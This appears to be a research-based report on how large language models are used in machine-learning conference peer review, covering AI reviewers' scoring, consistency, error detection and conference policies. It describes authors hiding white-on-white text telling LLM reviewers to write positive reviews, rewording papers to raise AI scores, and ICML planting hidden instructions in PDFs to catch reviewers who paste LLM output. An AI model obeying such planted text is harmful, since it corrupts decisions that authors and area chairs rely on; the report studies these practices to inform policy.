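Whatever LLM reviewers like about AI-written papers must be in the text, so authors could keep that advantage by disclosing less about how they wrote the papers. In a simulation where a single AI reviewer decided which papers to accept, declaring an agent lowered the acceptance rate of otherwise accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points, for the reviewers that significantly penalised it.

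On balance, the ICLR data are the better guide to current conferences because they cover real reviewers and real decisions. They suggest that any favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers is too small to matter much. The simulation is a better guide to what might happen if conferences let LLMs decide alone, though the size of the effect it found depends on papers with invented results. Sharma and colleagues worried that ICML's permissive policy would let in more weak LLM-assisted papers. The randomised ICML experiment found no rise in overall acceptances, but the conference didn't compare results for LLM-assisted and human-written papers.

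### When authors and reviewers use the same models

Hatzel and colleagues point out that authors who expect an LLM to read their submission have a reason to write for the LLM. The expectation is reasonable, since most papers at ICLR 2026 probably got at least one fully AI-generated review.

Suppose an author asks a model to critique a draft and gets ten objections, six of which no longer appear after revision. If two thirds of those six disappeared without being fixed, as in Li and colleagues' check of revised papers, four real problems remain that no longer appear in the model's output. A reviewer who asks a similar model for the paper's weaknesses gets four objections instead of ten, and has to notice the four hidden problems unaided. The reviewer may take the short list as a sign of quality, when it is partly a result of the author having used a model first. The LLM is then a much weaker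 check than it would have been on the original draft.

Tuning a paper for an AI reviewer works best if the writer and the reviewer use the same model, but scores from different models also agree to some extent. In Baumann and colleagues' test, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports a draft that got high scores from LLM reviewers built on models from several companies, although human readers found its abstract absurd. But when Google's ScientistTwo revised papers to raise their scores from one AI reviewer, the scores from another barely changed. Tuning a paper for one model probably carries over to others only in part.

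*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) found that asking a model to anticipate criticism when revising a paper can also change the paper's claims, and that an AI evaluator can prefer the changed version even though the evidence for it is no better. Authors who don't check such changes may submit claims they never meant to make. Automated research systems face a similar problem because, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the reviewing model usually comes from the same family as the one that wrote the paper.

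Some authors try to sway AI reviewers directly. In tests by Li and colleagues and by Baumann and colleagues, cosmetic rewording alone raised AI scores by 0.25 to 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that text hidden in a paper can still sway current models. Most conferences ban hidden text but allow rewording with an LLM, and they can't easily tell whether an author reworded a paper for human readers or for a model. Baumann and colleagues also found that the reworded papers became 6.5% more similar to each other, so if many authors did this, papers would start to sound alike.

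Companies set a precedent outside research by changing how they wrote their financial disclosures once they knew that machines were reading them, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers.

Authors have reasons to polish their papers even if no reviewer uses an LLM. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026 and compared reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers who scored the presentation one point higher also gave an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for their soundness and contribution scores. This doesn't prove that better writing raises ratings, because reviewers who like a paper may score everything about it generously. But if better writing does raise ratings, a tool that makes weak research read well would help that research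 with human reviewers too.

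## Are AI-assisted reviews more or less useful than human ones?

AI reviews are often better than human ones at finding technical errors and suggesting improvements, but worse at judging how much a paper matters. They seem most useful alongside human reviews, because several AI reviews of one paper tend to miss the same problems. Most of the evidence is about reviews that an LLM wrote alone, rather than reviews that a person wrote with some help from a chatbot, which are probably more common.

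### What a useful review does

In slides published by NeurIPS, the presenters propose evaluating AI reviewers by how well they serve the goals of peer review, which are to keep published research rigorous and to select the better or more interesting papers. Reviews also help authors improve their papers, including rejected ones. A review can serve some of these goals well and others badly. For example, a reviewer who finds a fatal mistake in a proof gives the area chair enough reason to reject the paper, but may not help the author improve it.

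A review's length and how good it looks to people are much easier to measure than its usefulness, but both measures can mislead. In a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022, researchers made reviews longer without adding anything useful, for instance by copying in the paper's abstract. Evaluators gave the original reviews an average of 3.73 out of 7 and the padded ones 4.29. The largest gain was for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new.

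Area chairs' ratings have a similar problem. At ICML 2026, area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive policy slightly higher, probably in part because those reviews were longer. The rating form in Kim and colleagues' paper also lists "appears to be fully LLM-generated" among the reasons for the lowest grade, so an area chair could mark down a correct and helpful review because of its style. Checking whether a review's criticisms are true and important gives better evidence.

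### AI feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

ICLR 2025 used LLMs to improve reviews that people had written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five LLMs, all versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted suggestions for the reviewer, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicks, and the last formatted the result. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, but did not propose new criticisms.

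About an hour after someone submitted a review, the system posted suggestions visible only to the reviewer and the programme chairs. Reviewers could ignore them. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

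The team randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of these, at about 50 cents each. It rated 2,692 others good enough without feedback, and its suggestions for the remaining 829 failed automatic quality checks.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. But the first figure leaves out reviews that needed no feedback, while the control group includes such reviews. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all the reviews selected for feedback, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

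Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. This result is weaker than it sounds because Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, whereas reviewers overall adopted about 18%. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that the researchers would have preferred some of them for their length alone.

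The comparisons between the two randomised groups avoid the selection problem and show smaller effects. Reviews in the feedback group grew by 21 words on average, against 7 in the control group. Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 6% longer, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the feedback made a minority of reviews more specific and led to slightly more discussion, but probably changed few decisions.

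In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the suggestions. These reviewers found the suggestions relevant but doubted that they added much of substance. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their own judgement of the paper.

One of the messages shows why. A reviewer complained that the authors tested their method mainly on one unpopular model, and named a better choice. The system called this comment helpful and advised the reviewer to also ask why the authors chose that model. Following that advice would make the comment longer and more polite, but the area chair would learn nothing more about whether the experiment was adequate.

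### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI went further and added a complete AI review to every paper in its main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. OpenAI covered the cost, which was under $1 a paper, by donating computing credits.

The system first converted each PDF to text and gave both the PDF and the text to an LLM. The LLM then assessed the paper in five stages, covering its research problem, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check mathematics and programs, and search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Finally, a second automated check looked for problems such as revealing the authors' identities, and people inspected the serious cases.

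AAAI labeled each AI review and showed it beside at least two human reviews in the first phase of reviewing. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewers.

AAAI asked authors and committee members to rate AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

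Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These ratings probably make the AI reviews look better than they are. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and authors have the most reason to resent a reviewer. They also can't blame a rejection on an AI review that gives no score. Biswas and colleagues report that the preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors. Respondents often complained that the AI reviews were too long, but length tends to make a review look thorough. The small share of authors and committee members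 who answered may also have had unusually strong opinions.

The most common criticism in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact badly. Commenters also said the reviews focused too much on small faults, misread equations and tables, and took too long to read.

AAAI is running a revised version of the system for its 2027 conference. The AI reviews still contain no ratings, and people make all the decisions. According to AAAI, reviewers will now see the AI review only after submitting their own. This stops the AI review from influencing their first opinion, though area chairs will read both.

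### Finding errors

A more objective test is to plant an error in a paper and see whether the review mentions it. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant 783 errors in papers that AAAI published in 2025. They ran the full system on each altered paper and compared it with asking an LLM for a review in a single prompt, which is closer to what a hurried reviewer would do.

| Where the planted error was | Found by a single request | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
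|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Problem and motivation | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance and related work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The system found about 50% more errors than the single request did, so the good results at AAAI-26 don't necessarily apply to reviews that people get by uploading a paper to a chatbot. Both were worst at finding errors related to significance. The system's significance stage found 53% of those errors by itself, but some of them were left out of the final review.

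An LLM also decided whether each review had found the error, and LLMs may spot errors invented by an LLM more easily than the mistakes researchers really make. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether the system is better or worse than they are. People miss a lot too, including fabricated references at ICLR 2026.

Models have become better at finding errors since GPT-4, but they still vary widely. In an early test reported in the NeurIPS slides, GPT-4 consistently found one planted error and sometimes another when steered. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The four LLMs tested caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

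Hamroun also had the four models review the articles without the flaws. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. Good journals print imperfect papers, so asking for major changes to a published article isn't always wrong. But a model that makes the same recommendation for every article doesn't help an editor choose between them.

A reviewer who objects to everything will catch most planted errors, so a good test must also count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this by mixing 15 unaltered papers with 45 altered copies and checking which objections to the unaltered ones are wrong. Three LLMs from different companies act as judges. They usually agree, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

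Few researchers have compared AI and human reviews of the same papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

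All three comparisons concern journals, where reviewers usually have more time than at a conference, so AI reviews might compare even better with the typical conference review. Replying to King and Worthington in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI reviews may do the job of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. The AAAI results support that division, since respondents valued the AI's suggestions much more than its judgment of what was important.

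### What AI reviews stress and neglect

Several studies suggest that LLMs pay less attention than people do to whether the work is new. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Compared with the human reviewers, the model put less emphasis on the novelty of the study design and the clarity of the presentation, and more on empirical rigour and technical implementation.

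The same thing seems to happen when people use LLMs for their own reviews. Wu and colleagues sorted the sentences of conference reviews into eight topics, such as originality, soundness and clarity. The shift away from originality was considerable at ICLR but slight at NeurIPS, perhaps because NeurIPS publishes few reviews of rejected papers.

However, Wu and colleagues compared LLM-assisted ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025 with reviews from 2023, so other changes in reviewing between those years may explain part of the difference. Different parts of their paper also contradict each other on clarity and replicability. Their finding on originality is more believable because it fits the results from GPT-5-mini and the complaints at AAAI.

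LLMs may be weak at judging novelty and significance because these judgments require knowledge of the field, whereas a model can check from the text alone whether a table supports a claim.

LLMs also find many of their objections in the appendix, where human reviewers rarely look. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, cites a study in which more than half of the weaknesses listed by AI reviewers came from the appendix. In a sample of real ICLR reviews, that share rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. ICLR doesn't require reviewers to read appendices, so this could be a gain if the problems are serious. It could also explain complaints about nitpicking.

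### Does a model give the same score twice?

In an October 2026 study at the University of Auckland, several models each reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to the news report *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

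Voss treats this as a failure of the most basic kind, but ten identical scores in a row is a very strict test. If every paper were equally hard to score, a model would pass it 56.5% of the time by giving its usual score in about 94% of reviews:

0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

Voss also reports that, for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other.

Other models are less steady. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review ten papers ten times each. For four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24, so two of its reviews of the same paper would differ by about 1.4 points on average. The researchers chose that model because it was the default in Google's chatbot, so reviewers might well use it.

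Human committees are much less consistent, but the figures aren't directly comparable. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) describes a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. The result implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again. The 2020 paper also simulated repeat reviewing at ICLR and found that this share fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. These figures measure agreement between different people, while the Auckland study measured a model's agreement with itself. Conferences don't ask reviewers to score the same paper twice from scratch, so there is no human figure to compare with the 56.5%.

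A fairer comparison is between how well different people agree and how well different models agree. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports that two ICLR 2023 reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.24 when their confidence was low and 0.49 when it was highest. Leysen and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.66 between the ratings of six AI reviewers. Two different models therefore seem to agree about as well as two people do. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which tested 19 models from three companies, reports that the verdict can also change when a company updates its model.

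Consistent scores aren't necessarily good ones. A model that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly consistent, and some models do score papers within a narrow range. Consistency could even make errors worse for authors. A paper that gets a bad human reviewer at one conference may get a better one at the next, but if both conferences relied on the same model, the paper would probably get the same mistaken objection again.

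### When many reviewers consult one model

Conferences ask for several reviews because one reviewer may see what another misses. That works only if reviewers make different mistakes. If n equally accurate reviewers make errors that correlate at ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth only 2.6 independent ones, and no number of extra reviewers would ever be worth more than 3.3.

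*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of up to eight LLM reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single LLM's score agreed with human reviewers as well as another human's did. But eight LLMs together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. Together, the eight also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The panel already included models from different companies. Mueller tried six remedies, including diversifying the models further, but none both made their judgements independent and improved the scores.

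Real reviews seem to be becoming more alike. Gusev used an LLM to list the problems that each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027.

Two reviews that a detector had flagged as AI text overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording might make two reviews seem to share more problems than they do, so Gusev had an LLM reword old human reviews while keeping their content. Overlap rose by less than one point, so similar wording doesn't explain most of the gap.

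But overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have taken ideas from an LLM and written them up themselves. The large increase in submissions may also have brought in more papers with obvious faults, which any reviewer would notice. Gusev calculates that if all reviews had changed only as much as the unflagged ones, overlap would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. This doesn't prove that LLMs caused the rest of the rise, since the flagged reviewers may differ in other ways.

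The loss of variety is still fairly small. Three reviews of a 2027 paper together raised 19.0 different problems on average, down from 19.9 the year before, and the third review added 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1. An area chair would hardly notice one missing criticism in twenty, but the loss matters if that criticism was the most important.

Repeated criticisms may do more damage than missing ones. The average number of problems that two reviews share almost doubled, from 0.61 to 1.10. An area chair who reads the same objection in two reviews will reasonably take it more seriously, because two people seem to have reached it independently. If both reviewers got it from the same model, it is only one opinion, and if it is wrong, the authors have to rebut it twice.

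AAAI's labelled reviews avoid part of this problem because the area chair knows which objections came from the AI. The label doesn't help if the human reviewers have privately consulted a similar model. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing. Their workload makes it tempting to consult a model. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that people who rely on AI reviews will gradually lose the skill of reviewing. They would then be less able to notice when the model is wrong.

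## What have conferences done about it, and has it worked?

Conferences have required people to disclose AI use, banned some uses and checked for them, and limited how many papers each author can submit. The checks seem to have caught only a small share of the people who broke the rules, mostly the careless ones. The submission limits are so new that there are few results, but ICLR's submissions roughly tripled in the first year of its limit.

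### Disclosure and responsibility

ICLR's two main rules for 2026 required authors, reviewers and area chairs to disclose any use of an LLM and made them responsible for whatever they submitted, even if an LLM had written it. ICLR derived both rules from its existing code of ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions and forbids false or misleading claims. The organisers didn't need new penalties because they could already reject work that broke the code, and a result invented by an LLM counted as a false claim by the author. ICLR didn't rule out papers produced entirely by an LLM, as long as a human author was accountable for them.

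The same rules covered hidden instructions. Some authors had put invisible text in their papers, such as white letters on a white background, telling an LLM to write a positive review. ICLR treats this as attempted collusion. If a reviewer posts the resulting positive review, ICLR holds the reviewer responsible too.

ICLR used AI detectors only to decide what people should look at. The organisers asked area chairs to consider flags from ICLR's two detectors when judging a review's quality, much as they would consider a review being far too short. The programme chairs didn't want to punish reviewers based on a detector alone, because detectors make mistakes and because a reviewer might have used an LLM for the wording but still have reasonable opinions. For papers, ICLR said it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

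The check for invented references led to rejections, and it partly explains why ICLR desk-rejected more papers than usual. It is much less clear what happened to the reviewers. In November 2025 the organisers warned that people who posted very poor reviews would face consequences, including desk rejection of their own papers, and planned a public update on those cases. In its March 2026 retrospective, ICLR mentions only that it will remove reviewers from the pool if area chairs repeatedly flagged their reviews as poor, and it doesn't give a number. Removal may not deter people who use LLMs to save time on reviewing, since they may be glad not to be asked again.

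Area chairs also had many reviews to check. Pangram Labs counted 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews, almost ten for each of ICLR's 1,634 area chairs, though ICLR's own list was probably shorter because two detectors had to agree. After reviewers' names leaked, ICLR also moved every paper to a new area chair, which probably made it harder to follow up on bad reviews.

The main objection to disclosure rules is that people can ignore them. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track wrote that they could not rely on authors' declarations because too many submissions appeared to break their rules. Honest authors may also be penalized, since AI reviewers gave lower ratings to papers that declared an agent had run the experiments. But a ban gives people even more reason to hide their AI use, as *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues. The post proposes that reviewers disclose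 how they used AI and be ready to provide evidence that others can audit.

For 2027, ICLR moved roughly in that direction by requiring reviewers who use an LLM to submit what they typed into it, along with their own earlier assessment. ICLR treats the assessment as misrepresentation if an AI tool wrote it or if it differs substantially from the final review, and the penalties may include desk rejection of all the reviewer's own papers. A detector should be more useful on the earlier assessment than on the final review, because reviewers have no legitimate reason to use an LLM for the earlier one. But a reviewer can still read an LLM's list of objections and type them out by hand. Gusev found that reviews of the same ICLR paper were more alike in 2027 than in 2026, so the new rule doesn't seem to have stopped reviewers from relying on LLMs.

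ICLR now requires authors to include a section on AI use in the paper itself. They must report help with the research, such as designing experiments or interpreting results, but ICLR only recommends reporting help with drafting the text or writing software code. Because the required list includes "implement methods", an author whose coding agent wrote the experiments may not know whether they must report it.

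CVPR, the main computer vision conference, will desk-reject any 2027 submission without a statement on LLM use, even if the authors used none. Reviewers may give confidential submissions only to LLM tools that the conference provides through OpenReview. CVPR can reject the reviewers' own papers if they upload a submission to an outside LLM. The provided tools won't assign scores or make decisions, but authors can't opt out of having their papers processed. Since July 2026, the journal TMLR has added one AI-generated review to every submission, which assesses only whether the work is sound. Approved tools deal with the confidentiality problem and remove one reason to use a private chatbot, but they can't stop reviewers from pasting their output into a review.

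### Banning LLMs and marking the PDFs

ICML banned all reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026, the organisers ran two small surveys of past reviewers, which drew 150 and 74 responses. They concluded that the community was divided and introduced both the conservative and permissive policies. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors who wanted no LLMs used on their paper had to be willing to review without them too. Kim and colleagues report that of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and the rest accepted either.

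ICML didn't put reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy under the conservative one. Reviewers who broke the ban had therefore either asked for the conservative policy or said they could accept it. ICML also warned them in its *LLM Policy* that breaking their assigned policy could get their own submissions rejected.

To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers, as some authors do. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes the method. Each PDF contained hidden text telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. Software had picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to an LLM and copied at least part of the output. A person then read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden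 text and was pointing it out.

The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews and, for the 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the pool. It also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their designated reciprocal reviewers were among those caught. There were 398 such reviewers. The other 108 people were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost no paper. (The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 people.)

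#### Why false accusations were unlikely

A detector has to judge whether text sounds like an LLM, and some people do write that way. The marked PDFs instead test for a coincidence. A person would have to use two particular phrases, out of more than ten billion possible pairs, in a review of the one paper that carried them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method had wrongly flagged even one review under the conservative policy. The 795 flags were about 1.5% of the reviews under that policy, which implies roughly 53,000 reviews in all. The chance of a wrong flag for any one of them was therefore about

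0.0001 / 53,000 ≈ 2 in a billion

At Pangram's reported error rate, the same 53,000 reviews would have produced about five false accusations.

The conservative policy's total ban also made violations easier to prove, because the organisers needed to show only that a reviewer had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, they would also have had to show that the reviewer had asked it for judgements and not only for better grammar. The organisers wrote that they were making no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

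Most of the 497 papers presumably had several authors, so co-authors also lost their submission because of a review they hadn't written. At ICML's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the papers would otherwise have been accepted. Some already had a full set of reviews, which were wasted, and area chairs had to find replacements for the deleted reviews. ICML presumably accepted these drawbacks because a reviewer has little else to lose. Under its 2026 rules, reviewers or area chairs who neglected their duties in other ways could also lose all their papers, while the top 25% of reviewers received free registration.

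#### Why it missed most violations

If LLM use was as common as in the ICML survey (22.5%), about 12,000 reviews under the conservative policy involved an LLM, and the marked PDFs caught roughly one in 15 of them. If it was as common as Pangram's 47.8%, they caught about one in 30. Both estimates are rough, partly because some reviewers may have used an LLM for only one of their papers.

The organisers did not expect to catch everyone. They described the method as suited to the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF to a language model and pastes the output into the form. In their tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer can defeat the method by removing the hidden text or rewriting the review. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so anyone who read the news could avoid it.

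Many of the violations that the hidden text missed were probably fairly mild, since reviewers most often reported using LLMs to polish their own text. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to fix the English in a critical paragraph they had written broke the conservative policy without giving the LLM the PDF. But some of the missed reviews must have been serious violations by people who knew about the hidden text and worked around it, and nobody knows how many.

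ICML took no action against reviewers under the permissive policy, although 36.5% of them admitted to at least one prohibited use. The limit on delegating judgement therefore carried no penalty in practice. Prohibited use is common outside peer review too. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways their organisation prohibited, and more than half reported concealing their use.

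The ban still had some effect, since LLM use was clearly lower under the conservative policy. A fifth or more of reviewers broke the ban, but most may have followed it. Even so, authors who required the conservative policy couldn't count on getting the LLM-free reviews ICML had offered them.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that rules about particular uses are hard to enforce. They think conferences may do better by building norms, giving reviewers examples of what is and isn't allowed, and improving the incentives to review well. ICML 2027 applies the permissive policy to every paper, so authors can no longer require a review without LLMs. The organisers say most people now support LLM use for tasks such as polishing, though not for judging papers. That is a reasonable response to the survey, but it keeps the rule that more than a third of the permissive-policy reviewers broke.

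### Desk-rejecting papers that an LLM wrote

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track had a stricter rule on authors' use of AI than the rest of the conference. Authors could use AI in their research and for copy-editing and similar changes, but they had to write the paper substantially themselves and state how they had used AI. The track chairs argued that AI text offers little benefit in a paper whose purpose is to make an argument.

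The chairs then used Pangram scores to enforce the rule, apparently those from the 100-word windows.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several solo-authored papers | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
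| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show they had followed the rule | 123 |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and normally allowed no appeal. About 123 papers scored at least 90% in the chairs' analysis, so the table probably counts some of these papers in the second row. Another 123 authors or teams had until 15 June 2026 to provide evidence.

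The chairs wanted a version history of the paper. Authors had to identify a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final version. They had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its edits. This is a better test than a detector score because it concerns who had the ideas. But the track's rules had asked authors for a statement about AI use, not for a record of their drafts. Someone who wrote the paper in a single file on a laptop might have followed the rule and been unable to prove it, although the chairs said they would consider other evidence.

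There seems to be no public count of how the 123 cases ended, so the final number of rejections could be anywhere from 178 to 301 (31% of all submissions).

The chairs enforced the rule less strictly than they had written it. About 605 papers scored at least 50% with the 100-word windows, and roughly 300 of them went on to review even though Pangram had flagged at least half of their text. A paper that scored 60% stayed in if its authors had declared their AI use and was rejected if they hadn't. This would have given authors a good reason to be honest, but they learned of the thresholds only after submitting. Some papers written entirely by an LLM could also get through, since three of the chairs' ten test papers scored below 90%.

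Critics object that detectors also punish legitimate use. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that one rejected researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%. The researcher argues that Pangram is too unreliable for such decisions because it is proprietary and uncalibrated. The scores could mean that Pangram flags human prose, or that the chairs had used AI for papers at venues that allowed it. Neither would show that the rejections were wrong, and none of the chairs' papers reached 80%, the lowest score at which the track acted against authors who had declared their AI use. But the example shows that serious researchers can produce papers with a lot of flagged text.

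A stronger version of the objection concerns authors who wrote a full draft in their own words and then had an LLM rework every paragraph. The chairs' small test of permitted editing can't rule out that this raises some papers' overall scores, which would probably affect people writing in a second language most. The second row of the table raises a different problem. Whether a paper with a score of 85% got a chance to appeal depended partly on how many other papers its author had submitted, which is not evidence about that paper's text.

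The chairs answered that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling responsible authors from irresponsible ones, so authors who use AI heavily should keep records. That seems a fair rule for the future, when authors will know about it before they start writing.

FAccT, the fairness conference whose papers the chairs had used for comparison, loosened its rules instead. In 2026 it prohibited LLM-generated text but allowed help with grammar and fluency if authors disclosed it. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors may now generate content with AI as long as they disclose it and take full responsibility, which matches the policy of the ACM, the computing society behind the conference.

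### Limits on submissions

Unlike the rules above, a cap on submissions applies whether or not authors use AI, so conferences don't have to detect it. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one paper on which no author is a qualified reviewer. A qualified reviewer must have had a paper accepted at one of about two dozen listed conferences and journals. ICLR flags excess papers when authors submit their abstracts. If authors are still over the limit at the final deadline, it rejects their papers at random until they are within it, which gives authors a reason to choose their best work themselves.

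ICLR's chairs set a cap of 20 papers per person, though they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many. They chose a high cap because junior researchers often can't control how many papers the head of their group signs, and a low one announced at short notice could have made them lose their own submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR 2026 authors were over the limit, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted.

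The cap affects few authors but could affect a larger share of papers. If ICLR had as many authors per submission as ICML, it had about 60,000 authors in 2026, and 0.2% of them is 120 people. Assuming, purely for illustration, that each was five papers over the limit, the cap would have removed at most 600 papers, about 3% of submissions.

The cap on newcomers probably matters more. Of the roughly 3,900 submissions in 2026 with no qualified reviewer, about 40% had an author with more than one such paper. If those authors typically had two each, the cap would have removed around 800 papers, or 4% of submissions. Together, the two caps would have offset only a small part of that year's 67% growth.

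#### What the caps cost

The newcomers' cap restricts some good researchers. Two doctoral students who have written three papers together, with no experienced co-author, can submit only one of the three. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that the rules will also constrain established researchers from other fields who have published outside the listed venues, and junior researchers who had good papers rejected from earlier conferences after poor reviews. They argue that without limits, reviewers would have too little time for any paper, including newcomers' papers.

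The chairs also admit that the rule encourages gift authorship, the listing of authors who did not contribute. A newcomer with five papers needs a qualified co-author on four of them, and a qualified researcher can lend their name with little extra work. A researcher who did this for 20 papers would still owe only six reviews, while the papers would need about 80. The 20-paper cap is partly meant to limit this practice. ICLR also bars authors from adding names after the abstract deadline and asks people to report offers of gift authorship by email. The chairs say they are monitoring for it, but they can't tell a gift co-author from a real one by looking at a submission form.

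After decisions, ICLR publishes the authors' names for every paper, including rejected ones. Authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline are named at once, and they can't delete it. The chairs think this matters more now, since people who ask for reviewers' time should be willing to put their names to the work. In a survey of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers that Kim and colleagues cite, respondents thought open reviewing could deter both careless AI-written papers and AI-generated reviews. However, ICLR has always named its authors, and its submissions have still grown enormously, so any deterrent effect has been too weak to prevent that growth. The policy also hurts newcomers more than others, because a bad first paper makes up a large part of their public record.

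#### First results

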